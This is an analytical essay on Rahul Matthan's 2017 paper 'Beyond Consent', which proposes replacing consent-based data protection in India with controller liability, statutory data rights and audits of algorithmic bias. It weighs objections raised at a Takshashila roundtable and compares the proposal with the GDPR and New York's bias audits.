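# Rahul Matthan's "Beyond Consent" and its alternative to consent-based data protection in India

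## Deciding whether consent can protect people

*Beyond Consent*, by Rahul Matthan, is a discussion document dated 19 July 2017 on how India should write its first data protection law, which would govern what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal and a fellow of the Takshashila Institution, the Bengaluru think tank that published the document. Its central proposal is that organisations should answer for the harm their use of data causes, whether or not people had agreed to that use. A footnote says the document is for "discussion and debate only" and does not necessarily state what Takshashila recommends. That October, Takshashila issued a policy advisory in its own name, *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector* (Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri, 2017), telling the telecom regulator that India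 urgently needed effective data protection norms. Manasa Venkataraman and Ajay Patri had also edited *Beyond Consent*.

India had little data protection law when Matthan wrote his paper. Rules issued in 2011 under the Information Technology Act, which Bishnoi sets out in *Let's Move Beyond Consent*, required a business that handled sensitive personal data to publish a privacy policy, get written consent (by letter, fax or email) before collecting the data, and let people withdraw that consent later, at which point the business could stop serving them. The Supreme Court had yet to decide *Puttaswamy*, the case on whether the Constitution protects privacy, and Matthan expected the ruling to leave his model largely intact. On 24 August 2017 nine judges held that privacy is a fundamental right, though with rare exceptions it does not bind private companies, only the State. Matthan also anticipated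 a new data protection law, but the government had not yet appointed anyone to draft it. It set up a committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, on 31 July, twelve days after the date on the paper.

Matthan had made the core of the case that April in *A new paradigm for privacy*, a column for the newspaper Mint. He objected that a consent rule makes the data subject (the person whom the data is about) judge whether a given use of data is in their interest, which they are badly placed to do. The data controller, the company or public body that decides how data is used, knows what it holds and what it intends to do with it. He therefore proposed a duty for controllers modelled on company law. A director owes a fiduciary duty to the company and must put its interests above those of the shareholder who appointed him, and a controller would owe a similar duty to the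 data subject. Matthan recognised that this would be difficult to apply to lenders, because a bank that served only the borrower's interests would look only at facts that favour the loan. In such cases, he proposed that the controller need only process data fairly and without discrimination. He thought India was lucky to be legislating late, since it had no "baggage" of consent-based privacy law to undo. In *Do not let mind-reading AI violate our cognitive liberty*, Matthan (2025) recalls that when he first worked on a data protection law, he thought notice and consent would be enough.

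### Three arguments against consent

Matthan criticises what he calls the Consent Model, in which a person's agreement to stated terms makes the use of their data lawful. He says that agreement also frees the controller from liability for whatever follows. He grants that the model worked when organisations collected little data, had few other uses for it and rarely passed it on, because people could then know what they were agreeing to.

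His first argument is that people now agree to consent requests without reading them, because there are too many and they are too dense. He calls this consent fatigue. One of the studies he cites, by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, found that 74% of users skipped the privacy policy. According to *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), the rest spent under 90 seconds on documents that take about half an hour to read.

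He also cites a 2008 estimate, from McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, that reading every privacy policy would have cost the United States more than $781 billion in people's time. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. McDonald and Cranor estimated from audience figures that an American internet user visited about 1,462 different sites a year, 467 at work and 995 at home, so reading every policy would take each person 244 hours. They valued an hour at work at twice the average wage ($35.86) and an hour at home at a quarter of it ($4.48), which gave $3,534 for each of the 221 million Americans online.

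The dollar figure is hypothetical, since hardly anybody reads the policies, and it depends heavily on the assumption that an hour at work is worth eight times an hour at home. As a result, the third of policies that people would open at work accounts for $617 billion of the total. McDonald and Cranor gave $781 billion as the middle of a range from $560 billion to $1.1 trillion, so Matthan's "exceeded" is a little strong. The time estimate is more reliable. Reading the policies would have taken 40 minutes a day, when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online.

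The second argument is about connected databases. Controllers now build databases with interfaces that let other programs extract data, and they combine one dataset with another. In *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability*, a 2017 Founding Fuel interview about the paper, Matthan gave the example of combining someone's fitness-tracker records with their food purchases and location. That person may have agreed to each collection, and even to the combination, but however carefully they read, they cannot work out what the combined data will reveal, because the insights are often unpredictable.

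The third problem is machine learning. Indian law did not require consent for collecting non-personal data, but algorithms can find patterns in small pieces of seemingly harmless data and build an accurate profile of a person. A company can then infer sensitive facts without ever asking for them. In the interview, Matthan asked what the point of the consent filter is if companies can do this.

Only some of these problems show that consent cannot work. Consent fatigue mainly shows that companies and lawmakers have handled consent badly. Shorter policies and fewer requests would reduce the 244 hours, perhaps by a lot. Better drafting would not help with another problem Matthan raised in the interview, which is that people who refuse WhatsApp's terms lose contact with their friends, so they hardly have a real choice. Linked databases are different because people are asked to consent before the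 information they would need exists. A law could require fresh consent for every new combination of data, but the extra requests would bring the fatigue back.

The third argument, about machine learning, is weaker than it looks without the support of the second. It shows that the consent rule covers too little, but a lawmaker could extend the rule by treating an inferred profile as personal data and requiring permission before anyone creates it. Even then, people would not know what they were permitting, because the pattern is unknown until the algorithm finds it.

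Matthan writes that even the most skilled data scientists cannot predict how these algorithms will process the data they receive. If so, the controller cannot fully foresee the outcome either, which weakens the April column's argument that liability should fall on the party who can. In the interview, Matthan gives a better reason for holding the controller liable, one that does not depend on foresight. If a company's algorithm gave a gender-biased result that nobody intended, he would still hold the company liable because it controlled the process.

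Research on Indian users since then mostly supports the first argument. Athar, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Nobody should control the end user*, surveyed 428 people in May and June 2024 about cookie banners, the pop-ups through which websites ask permission to track visitors. About 68% thought the banners did not clearly explain what the cookies were for. Half had trouble finding the "Reject" button, against 21% for "Accept". Of the 183 people who said they accepted cookies only sometimes, 94 picked "Agree and Close" when a banner's only alternatives were to learn more or to leave the site. But when a banner offered a plain refusal, 45% took it and only 11% consented. People therefore seem to use a real choice when they get one, which supports the case for repairing consent. The respondents answered questions about screenshots, over half of them lived in one state, Uttar Pradesh, and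 most were students or professionals.

Consent seems to protect people with less experience of the internet less well. Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 new smartphone users in and around Indian cities for *I Just Press Allow* and found that they had incomplete or wrong ideas of what apps collect. Relatives and local intermediaries often made the privacy decisions for them, so the person who presses "Allow" may not be the person the data is about. Counts of reading hours don't capture this problem. The participants were volunteers found through acquaintances and phone shops, so they cannot represent all new users.

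### The case for keeping consent

Takshashila held a roundtable on the paper on 4 September 2017, which Matthan chaired. Twelve people took part, including Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society, Kiran Jonnalagadda of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a researcher from the Software Freedom Law Centre, three people from the investment firm Omidyar Network, two from the IFMR Finance Foundation, and the head of policy for a member of Parliament. None of the large consumer internet companies sent anyone. Venkataraman and Patri (2017) wrote up the discussion in *Charting a New Framework for Data Protection in India* without attributing points to speakers or including Matthan's answers. However, he had faced several of the same objections in public during the preceding weeks.

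Participants first discussed how consent gives people agency. It lets a person refuse to deal with a company whose terms they distrust. It also lets them trust a company despite some likelihood of harm, and participants thought people should be able to make that judgement themselves.

Matthan responds that people can exercise autonomy after their data is collected. In an online discussion that Founding Fuel hosted on 1 September, a week after the *Puttaswamy* ruling, he said the judges seemed to favour the European, consent-based approach and that he disagreed. Most readers took the Court's emphasis on autonomy to mean that a company must ask before collecting data. He thought a right to stop the company from using the data afterwards would work equally well, and the paper includes this as the right against processing. He hoped that India Stack, a set of shared digital systems whose "consent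 architecture" was then being built, would let people switch particular uses of their data on and off.

This is the weakest of his replies. He admitted in the August interview that it is hard to know who has collected the data. People can't switch off a use they don't know about, and his second and third arguments imply that they mostly don't know. His editors may also have been drawn to the older idea. In their summary for the roundtable, Venkataraman and Patri describe the autonomy principle as the power to decide how much data one is willing to share, whereas "Beyond Consent" assumes that nobody can prevent collection and offers control only over what happens afterwards.

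Some participants called the proposal paternalistic. They said a law that overrides a person's consent looks like a State claiming to know what is best for people, which in a democracy has implications well beyond data. The charge is only partly right. Matthan's alternative, the Rights Model, gives people statutory data rights that they cannot sign away and makes companies liable for harm regardless of consent. It does not restrict collection, so people can still hand over whatever data they like, and companies can still ask for consent. Matthan expected global firms to keep asking because other countries require it, but in India a signed form would give them no defence. People would, however, lose the power to give up compensation in advance. Someone who would gladly accept a risk in return for a cheaper service may no longer be offered that bargain, because the company has to price in its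 liability. This would disadvantage well-informed risk-takers, though Matthan would have to reply that there are very few of them.

A milder proposal was to require short notices in plain language, on the view that legal jargon is what defeats consent. Matthan doubted that this would solve the problem. He told Founding Fuel in August that a notice is of no use to someone who cannot tell from it what harm might follow. Later research gives him some support on narrower grounds. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* points out that a clear sentence fails to inform anyone if it sits in a section that readers skip. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested people's understanding with a quiz. One group spent an average of 18.6 seconds on the policy, and those in it who admitted to not reading it fully spent an average of 6.5. Some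 participants who felt they had understood little did improve on a second attempt at the quiz, so comprehension can be raised, but a quiz at every website would probably add to consent fatigue.

The most developed compromise at the roundtable was a "consent+" model. Consent would normally govern the relationship between person and company. Liability regardless of consent would apply only in specified circumstances, where one could reasonably infer that the person had not agreed to harm or to the probability of it. If a click on unread terms does not count as agreeing to harm, the exception covers nearly every case and consent+ is effectively Matthan's model. If a broad clause in those terms does count, companies will write broad clauses and little will change. The participants' two narrower suggestions were more convincing. One was to let consent give way in sectors where harm is likely and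 keep its primacy elsewhere. The other was to apply accountability where nobody can obtain consent beforehand, as when a company turns aggregate data into data about identifiable people. This second suggestion accepts a good part of Matthan's argument about machine learning.

Outside the roundtable, the advocate N. S. Nappinai also argued that a robust law needs both consent and accountability, as quoted in Livemint's *Privacy laws* (11 August 2017). Her example was social media, where one user's post can disclose facts about many other people who never consented. She thought neither consent nor accountability was enough by itself for such data, and that India should at least adopt a "right to be forgotten".

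The example is a stronger argument against consent than against accountability, because the people in the post never saw any terms, while the Rights Model gives them rights against whoever processes their data, with or without a contract. Nappinai and Matthan also disagree less than it sounds, because he would let companies keep asking for consent. They differ on whether taking someone's data without asking is wrong in itself. A law that requires both consent and accountability would presumably treat it as a wrong even if no harm followed, but Matthan's would not.

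In the same article, Prakash defended consent for its certainty. Matthan conceded this in theory but questioned whether anyone benefits from that certainty when truly informed consent is impossible to obtain. He preferred to leave the judgement about harm to the controller, who is far better able to make it.

Matthan said that if he could make one exception to replacing consent with accountability, it would be for children. He was answering a participant in the September discussion who had asked about the American statute on children's online privacy and remarked that adults themselves do not understand the risks. He also said that the paper had not specifically covered the matter and that children would need a special framework. He did not say whose consent he had in mind. The American law relies on parents' consent, and a parent who cannot foresee what linked databases will reveal about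 themselves can hardly foresee what they will reveal about a child.

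## Setting the rights, the harms and who pays

Matthan's alternative to consent begins with three principles. Accountability makes a controller answer for harm that results from a security breach or from its processing of data, whatever the person agreed to. Autonomy lets people restrict what a controller does with their data after collecting it. Security requires the controller to keep data safe from collection to final use, and Matthan would punish failure to do so with a fine or imprisonment even if nobody was harmed.

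Matthan thinks accountability makes several familiar rules unnecessary. He would drop the rule that people choose whether a company may collect their data, because that choice assumes they understand the consequences. He would drop limits on passing data to third parties for the same reason. He would also drop purpose limitation, which confines a controller to the purpose for which it collected the data, because a purpose that nobody meaningfully agreed to is no real limit. He told Founding Fuel that companies also word their purposes very broadly so that they can use the data for other things later.

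The argument against purpose limitation is weak because it works only if the limit gets its force from consent. A statute could hold a company to its announced purpose whether or not anyone had agreed to it. Matthan himself seems to need the rule. To prevent discrimination, he wants processing to bear a "demonstrable relationship" to the purpose of collection, and the auditors he proposes would look for database queries that fall outside that purpose. In *A Data Protection Framework for India*, their February response to the Srikrishna Committee's consultation, Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2018) asked for civil penalties on companies that process data for purposes other than those they stated.

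### Four rights and four harms

The Rights Model lets controllers collect data freely and in return gives everyone four statutory rights over data about them, whether or not the law classes it as personal. These rights protect even people who have no contract with the controller. In *Consent, accountability and processing under the data protection law*, the Internet Democracy Project's account of discussions held in 2018, Matthan gives the example of a smart speaker that picks up a visitor's conversation. Unlike the owner, the visitor never agreed to a contract with the manufacturer.

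The right to fair treatment requires controllers to avoid bias when they process data to make decisions about people. Matthan's example is a bank whose algorithm finds a pattern in its existing data and starts refusing loans to people from disadvantaged castes, including those with good credit. The right to information lets people find out what data a controller holds about them, how it has used the data and who has had access to it. It also lets them require the controller to correct mistakes. The right to data security obliges controllers to store, process and transfer data safely.

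The right against processing lets people tell a controller to stop processing their data. Matthan imagines an online dashboard that shows people every use of their data, lets them switch off particular uses, and warns them what they will lose. Without location data, for instance, a map service can't give turn-by-turn directions. In the September 2017 discussion on Founding Fuel, a participant objected that it was "way too much to ask" of firms to disclose every way they process data, and asked for precedents. Matthan replied that data protection laws around the world commonly include a right to stop processing, though that is a precedent only for the right, not for the dashboard. The participant then distinguished between letting an app use one's location and letting it build a history of places visited or choose advertisements. Matthan agreed that the right should cover this distinction,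 but people can only make it if the company discloses what it does with their data.

In BloombergQuint's *Data Protection* (March 2018), Matthan added a right to move one's data between providers. He had in mind patients who want a second opinion and have to fight their hospital to transfer their records.

Matthan also lists four kinds of harm, while accepting that no list can be complete. Financial harm includes anything one can put a price on, even without an actual loss. Reputational harm is damage to someone's social standing, as when they struggle to find a job or face persecution for crimes somebody else committed in their name. Manipulation of choice happens when a controller uses a person's data to narrow the information, products or services available to them. The controller may recommend things but must not cut people off from everything it did not recommend. Discrimination is unfair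 treatment in the products or services a person is entitled to. Both manipulation and discrimination breach the right to fair treatment.

A controller owes compensation only if its breach of a right leads to harm, but no harm on Matthan's list corresponds to the right to information or the right against processing. If a company ignores someone's request to stop tracking their location, and the person loses no money, reputation or opportunity as a result, the company has broken the law but owes them no compensation. Matthan calls for severe penalties on controllers that fail in their duties, but security is the only case in which he clearly applies them without harm. The gap is serious because he relies on the right against processing to preserve people's autonomy once consent is gone.

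The list is also narrower than European law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, provides compensation for "material or non-material damage", which can include distress. If strangers read someone's medical records, that person's distress would fit poorly into Matthan's four categories unless their reputation also suffered.

### Putting things right

A controller that has caused harm must first try to undo it, for example by resetting its records so that the person is back where they were. In one passage Matthan requires compensation only if the harm cannot be undone, and in another he requires both. Requiring both is better, because correcting a record does not compensate the person for what they lost while it was wrong. If an algorithm caused the harm, the controller must also fix the algorithm and notify the people it may have affected. The controller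 must give notice of an actual or suspected data breach within 24 hours of discovering it.

By February 2018, Matthan and colleagues no longer wanted a fixed deadline for breach notices. They thought even 72 hours was unrealistic, because notices sent that early would contain too little information to be useful. Under their proposal, companies would tell individuals only about breaches that carried a significant risk of substantial harm, and would report to the authorities only if a breach was large (they suggested more than 10,000 people) or involved significant risk. They worried that too many notices would make people ignore the important ones, a problem much like consent fatigue. However, companies would judge the seriousness of their own breaches.

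In the BloombergQuint article, Matthan separated two kinds of agreement that people usually give with one click. A person must still agree to join a service, but their agreement to how it uses their data would not protect the company from liability for harm.

The 2017 paper is less clear about clauses that limit how much a company has to pay. Matthan wants to dissuade controllers from limiting their liability to "unrealistically low sums", which suggests that he might accept a realistic limit, but he then says that the statute should stop companies from using consent to limit their liability at all. The statute would need the outright ban, because companies would otherwise put the limit in the same terms that nobody reads.

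### Several controllers, one loss

When databases are linked, it can be impossible to say how much each controller contributed to a harm. Matthan therefore proposes joint and several liability, under which the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the controllers responsible. He told Founding Fuel that if he were harmed, he might sue the richest controller, whose only defence would be that it had not caused the harm. A company that shared data would keep its liability, so it would have a strong reason to anonymise the data properly first. He said that "completely anonymised" data can do no harm. But companies may find complete anonymity hard to achieve, since he also says that algorithms can build a personal profile from seemingly harmless fragments.

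The European Union has a similar rule. Each responsible controller is liable for the entire damage unless it proves that it was "not in any way responsible". A controller that has paid in full can claim back the others' shares. Matthan doesn't mention such a right, but an Indian statute would probably need one, because otherwise a rich company with a minor part in the harm could end up paying for all of it.

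He also does not say in the July paper what should happen to a controller that took every reasonable care, so as written, the controller would have to pay. In October, Matthan and colleagues told the telecom regulator that a controller should escape liability if it can prove due diligence. Requiring the controller to prove this is fair, since it knows its own systems, but the defence is a large concession because anyone treated unfairly by a carefully tested algorithm would get nothing. The defence is also hard to reconcile with another line in the same submission, which makes a controller liable for any security breach, even a harmless one.

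In February 2018, Matthan and colleagues retreated further, rejecting strict liability (liability without fault) as too stringent for a country's first data protection law. They also gave up joint liability because they thought it unfair to make a company that had obeyed the law pay for another's failure. Instead, companies would divide the risk by contract.

The European Parliament proposed something close to this while the GDPR was a draft. Its amendments, which the Council of the European Union (2014) circulated, kept joint liability unless the controllers had a written agreement about their responsibilities. The final regulation contains no such exception. The fairness argument has some force, but the injured person is not a party to these contracts and usually can't see them. Letting a controller that paid compensation claim it back from the others would have dealt with most of the unfairness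 while burdening the victim less.

### The 5% ceiling

Matthan writes that GDPR penalties are "in the order of 5%" of a controller's global turnover, but the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. That maximum applies to violations of the basic principles of processing or people's rights. For most of a controller's other duties, including security and breach notices, the maximum is 2% or €10 million. Matthan may have got his number from the European Parliament's amendments, which appear in a Council of the European Union document and include a maximum of 5% or €100 million, but he cites no source. In February 2018, Matthan and colleagues used 4%. They applied it to average domestic turnover over three years because a global company might face penalties in several countries at once.

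A bigger difference is what the percentage limits. In Europe it limits fines, and the GDPR sets no ceiling on compensation. Matthan first uses 5% as a benchmark for penalties, but when he describes the powers of the Data Commissioner, his proposed regulator, he says damages can "under no circumstances" exceed 5% of the entity's global turnover. He also says that controllers must compensate people for the full extent of their loss, which conflicts with the ceiling whenever the loss exceeds it.

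This would rarely happen to a large company, but it would happen to small firms, and Matthan told Founding Fuel that he expects some of the worst leaks to come from small firms. He also said in the same interview that a small firm could face fines as large as Facebook's, but a ceiling based on the firm's own turnover rules that out.

In their February 2018 response, Matthan and colleagues propose a better arrangement, in which the regulator could award compensation up to a limit and larger claims would go to an appellate tribunal. Because the limit would only determine who hears a case, victims could still recover everything they had lost.

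### An invented example

Suppose a small lender with an annual turnover of ₹200 million buys credit scores from a data broker with a turnover of ₹4 billion. (The firms and figures are invented.) Neither firm asks about caste, but the broker's model relies on addresses and phone-bill histories, which are partly correlated with it. As a result, the lender turns down 2,000 creditworthy applicants from a disadvantaged caste, all of whom had ticked a box allowing it to use outside data. Each of them borrows ₹100,000 elsewhere for a year at 30% interest instead of 18%, which costs an extra ₹12,000 per person and ₹24 million in total.

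The lender cannot use the ticked box as a defence. The broker is liable too, even though the applicants have never heard of it, because they have rights against anyone who processes their data. The firms have breached the right to fair treatment, and the harms are discrimination and financial loss. They must correct the scores, reconsider the applications, fix the model and tell the people affected. The 24-hour rule does not apply because there was no data breach.

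Under the July 2017 design, the applicants can claim the whole ₹24 million from either firm, up to that firm's ceiling. The ceiling is ₹10 million for the lender and ₹200 million for the broker, so they should claim from the broker, which would have to pay in full. If the broker is bankrupt, or avoids liability by proving due diligence as the October submission would allow, the applicants can recover only ₹10 million from the lender, or ₹5,000 each.

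This assumes that the ceiling covers all claims from one incident, which Matthan doesn't specify. If it applied to each complaint separately, a claim for ₹12,000 would fall far below it, and the lender would owe 12% of its annual turnover in total.

### Proving the harm

The applicants in this example would have trouble finding out that anyone had wronged them, because each would see only a refusal. The right to information would let them see their own score and who supplied it, but someone would have to compare many applicants to detect discrimination.

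Pranesh Prakash said in the Livemint article that under a consent rule, a person doesn't necessarily have to prove a specific harm. He said an accountability rule might require such proof, which would be difficult, and "especially impossible given the current state of courts".

Matthan replied there only to Prakash's other objection, which was about certainty. Prakash had compared the controller's new duty to the one that a doctor, lawyer or accountant owes a client. This duty gives a company more freedom, for instance to use data anonymously, but makes it less clear in advance what the law allows. Matthan answered that informed consent is impossible anyway. That is a fair point on behalf of data subjects, but it does not help a company that wants to know whether its new product is lawful. The February 2018 response helps more. In it, Matthan and colleagues proposed that industry bodies write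 codes of practice for the regulator to approve, and that a company could cite its adherence to a code as evidence of compliance.

On the problem of proof, Matthan conceded in the BloombergQuint article that a layperson can hardly detect harm from an algorithm until it is too late. He proposed that independent auditors, his Learned Intermediaries, look for it early. An auditor could make the comparison that the refused applicants cannot. The February response also recommended class actions, with discriminatory algorithms as the example, so that the applicants could share the cost of a case. Auditors and class actions together would make Prakash's objection much weaker where many people suffer the same measurable loss.

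The objection still holds for harms that are slow or have several causes. Subhashis Banerjee, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, made this point about a later government bill in *Gaps in data protection* (2023). He agrees with Matthan that companies should not be able to use consent to avoid responsibility. But he argues that indirect harms, such as those from linking separate databases into a misleading picture of someone, are often too subtle and long-term for complaints and penalties to work. He therefore wants strict standards that apply before any harm occurs, including purpose limitation. His argument applies equally to the Rights Model, which relies on liability after the fact and abandons purpose limitation, at least officially.

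According to Venkataraman and Patri, participants at the September 2017 roundtable asked whether a company becomes liable as soon as it identifies someone from scattered data, or only when harm follows. Matthan's list of harms does not include identification by itself. The Internet Democracy Project quotes Vidushi Marda, of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, as saying that the law should set a higher standard for what companies may collect in the first place, because an address can reveal a person's income or caste. Matthan asked in the same round of discussions why anyone should worry about notice if a company is not going to use the data to harm people. But nobody can be sure of that when the company collects the data. His security rule already punishes controllers for exposing people to risk, and he could have treated identification the same way without giving up the rest of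 the model.

The roundtable also discussed how hard it can be to trace which of several controllers caused a harm. Joint liability is a good answer because the victim needs to find only one of those responsible. Matthan and his colleagues dropped it, so under their February 2018 scheme someone would have to examine how each company had processed the data and decide which was at fault.

Finally, participants suggested grading the rights, so that the threshold for proving harm would depend on how sensitive the data was. The July paper has no such grades, possibly because of how Matthan understands machine learning. If an algorithm can infer caste from an address, the address is about as sensitive as the caste. Matthan and colleagues later argued that compensation should depend on the harm and not on the type of data. Their argument is mostly persuasive, but a lower threshold for health records,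 for example, would have eased Prakash's problem of proof, because patients could claim for a leak without having to show how it had harmed them.

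## Checking data controllers, hearing complaints and binding the State

Under the Rights Model, each company judges how far its duty to people extends, at least until somebody complains. Matthan expects companies to interpret the duty in their own favour. Complaints may also come too late, because a biased pattern can stay hidden for years while it affects large numbers of people. His Learned Intermediaries would therefore inspect controllers periodically.

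The learned intermediaries proposed in "Beyond Consent" would be technical specialists trained to spot bias in the output of machine-learning systems. They would also check that controllers meet the statute's security standards, which an expert advisory board would keep up to date. In an August 2017 interview with Founding Fuel, Matthan compared the intermediaries to the chartered accountants who audit every company's books each year. He wanted them to correct inadvertent mistakes and thought the law should punish only those who set out to do harm. He admitted he was proposing the idea "without any level of detail".

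### Three stages of audit

The audit starts with database queries, which are a controller's requests for information from its own records. Controllers would have to publish their queries about people, and auditors would look for suspicious ones. Matthan's example is a bank that looks up the caste of loan applicants. In the Founding Fuel interview, he imagined a government searching a database for Muslims. He would accept this only if the government wanted to arrange safe passage for the Haj pilgrimage.

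This stage can catch a controller that openly asks for something it has no good reason to know. But as the Haj example shows, an auditor also has to find out why somebody ran the query. A lender that never asks about caste can still discriminate by using addresses and phone bills, and its queries would look innocent. Matthan also doesn't explain how an auditor would know that the published list is complete.

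Matthan thinks publishing a company's queries would not harm its rights over its algorithms. Venkataraman and Patri report that participants at the September roundtable were less sure, and found it easier to imagine the rule applying to State bodies. Their worry is reasonable, because competitors could learn from a lender's queries which facts it considers. Showing the queries only to auditors, under a duty of confidentiality, would remove most of the problem.

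The query review also depends on purpose limitation, which Matthan claims to have discarded. The bank's caste query is irrelevant only because the bank's purpose is to assess loans. Perhaps he means only that such a query should prompt the auditor to look for actual harm. That reading doesn't work for the State, because he says that public bodies should process only data relevant to their purpose. A lawmaker who wanted these audits would need to keep some purpose limitation, or at least make controllers record a purpose that auditors can check queries against.

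In the next stage, the black-box audit, the auditor compares an algorithm's inputs with its outputs, without seeing how it works. Suppose an auditor assembles two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, one from a disadvantaged caste and one from other castes, with the same spread of incomes, debts and repayment records. Suppose also that the lender's system approves 54% of the disadvantaged group and 72% of the others. The gap of 18 percentage points is more than eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75. In hiring, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

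The audit would show that the system treats similar people differently, but not why. It could also miss some of the bias if past discrimination damaged the disadvantaged group's repayment records, because matching applicants on those records hides the effects of that discrimination. The auditor must also know each applicant's caste, but the query review would flag a bank that looked it up, so the law would have to let auditors gather this information separately.

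Auditors can also miss a disparity by pooling results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that the software company pymetrics had scored from how applicants played online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. A query review would probably have missed the disparity, because the games did not overtly include demographic information and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. A black-box audit can find it only if the auditor separates the results by job.

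If the black-box results look harmful, the auditor can require access to the algorithm. Inspecting it might reveal the cause of the disparity, such as a lending model's heavy reliance on addresses. Matthan suggests using open-source algorithms where possible, so that auditors can see how they work while the company's proprietary details stay protected. But if these algorithms are as unpredictable as he says, auditors may learn little from the code and would probably learn more from the training data and further tests. Because auditors get access only after a bad black-box result, they will never inspect an algorithm whose bias the black-box audit missed.

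### Bias, noise and timing

Matthan admits that no standard defines bias. He leaves the auditor to decide, subject to occasional checks by the Data Commissioner. Defining bias is partly a mathematical problem. In *Authorisation and access control architecture as a framework for data and privacy protection*, Banerjee (2018) cites work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan to argue that fairness cannot always be guaranteed. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a credit score generally cannot represent the same risk in both groups and also make errors equally often in both. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same lender. A statute could set one test for lending and another for hiring, so companies would at least know what they have to pass.

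The paper's only example of how an auditor might fix a biased algorithm is to add noise, or random variation, so that the bias gets "fuzzed out". This generally doesn't work, because noise raises scores about as often as it lowers them in each group, leaving the average gap between groups the same.

Enough noise can narrow the gap in approvals, but only by making the decisions worse. If the lender in the black-box example decided a fifth of its applications by tossing a coin, it would approve 53.2% of the disadvantaged group and 67.6% of the others, a ratio still below 0.8. It would have to toss a coin for more than a quarter of them to pass the four-fifths rule, and it would then refuse many reliable borrowers from both groups. Noise is useful for hiding individuals in published statistics, which is a different problem. To remove bias, someone usually has to find its source and change the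 data or the model.

Matthan also concedes that black-box audits and algorithm reviews come after the fact. He leaves open how well auditors could prevent bias, and how to compensate everyone affected by a pattern that nobody noticed for years. Periodic audits should reveal such patterns sooner, and a law could require an audit before a controller first uses a high-risk system, though Matthan doesn't propose this.

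### Who would be audited, and by whom

An official authority would certify the auditors. Matthan would make audits compulsory for controllers above a certain size and those whose business could cause especially serious harm, and the law would only recommend them for other small firms and start-ups. Participants at the roundtable worried that the cost would hold back start-ups and proposed grading audits by a company's size and finances. In the Founding Fuel interview, Matthan accepted that small and medium companies would suffer most, since they already pay for a yearly financial audit, but said they benefit from data and would have to bear the cost. The paper's rule is better than either position. A three-person company that holds medical records should have an audit, while a shop with a customer list probably doesn't need one.

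India already had security audits, mainly through CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency. According to Venkataraman and Patri, participants thought these audits often did little to improve security while making systems more complex and expensive. The participants wanted India to study what had gone wrong before adding another audit. Matthan's proposal does not address this problem, and certifying auditors will not help much if the audit tests the wrong things.

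Matthan also suggests publishing the auditors' findings as ratings, like credit ratings. He hopes customers will move to companies with an "AAA" for privacy and companies will come to see the rating as a badge of honour. A grade is much easier to read than a privacy policy. But Matthan says people can't easily leave WhatsApp because their friends use it, and a poor rating wouldn't change that. He also doesn't say who would pay the auditors. Credit rating agencies mostly take fees from the companies they rate, which gives them a reason to rate generously.

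New York City has tried something similar. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated hiring tools have had to get a bias audit every year and publish a summary. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the comparison group's. The law does not require a tool to meet any threshold, so an employer can publish a result like this and keep using the tool.

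Many of the audits also used poor data. In 83% of them, the data lacked the race or sex of some applicants. An employer could rely on results from other companies that used the same tool, and some auditors tested tools on randomly generated scores. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They knew of no enforcement by the city. That may change, since the responsible department now has more staff and money and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients.

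New York's audits also cover only part of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency in which women made up 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity. But women were shortlisted for full-time jobs at only 0.76 times the rate of men, and the audit found pay gaps between men and women in 15 of 20 sectors. An audit of overall hiring rates, such as New York requires, would have missed both the shortlisting disparity and the pay gaps.

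Matthan's plan is stronger than New York's because his auditors could demand the algorithm and controllers would be liable for the harm those auditors found. But the New York audits failed mostly because of practical details that he leaves open, such as which data an auditor must use and what happens after a bad result.

### Preventing misuse and representing people

Banerjee has called since 2018 for rules that apply before any harm occurs. In *Protecting data privacy*, Banerjee and Sharma (2018) give the example of someone who loses a job and may never know whether the employer had seen their medical records or whether the official explanation was true.

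They propose that a controller submit its data-processing programs to a regulator, which would audit and approve them in advance. The regulator would issue an authorisation token for each request to access data, and the system could check the token and the program before releasing any data. The regulator and the controller would keep separate logs that neither could later disown, and neither could access the data without the other. For example, researchers studying why so many Indian children are stunted might want to combine health records with families' purchases of subsidised food. The regulator of each database would first have to approve their program.

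Banerjee and Sharma would keep consent and add Matthan's rights alongside it. Their system would log every access, which would solve the problem of incomplete query lists. It would do less about bias, since a regulator could approve a discriminatory lending model without realising it. Banerjee accepts that people would still have to scrutinise algorithms and how they are used.

The main difficulty is the amount of work. A company that changes its models every week would need approval every week, and Banerjee and Sharma want a regulator for every database. They themselves warn that a slow or overbearing regulator could stifle innovation. The system makes most sense for large public databases, which people often can't avoid and whose misuse could do enormous damage. Matthan's periodic audits are more realistic for most private companies.

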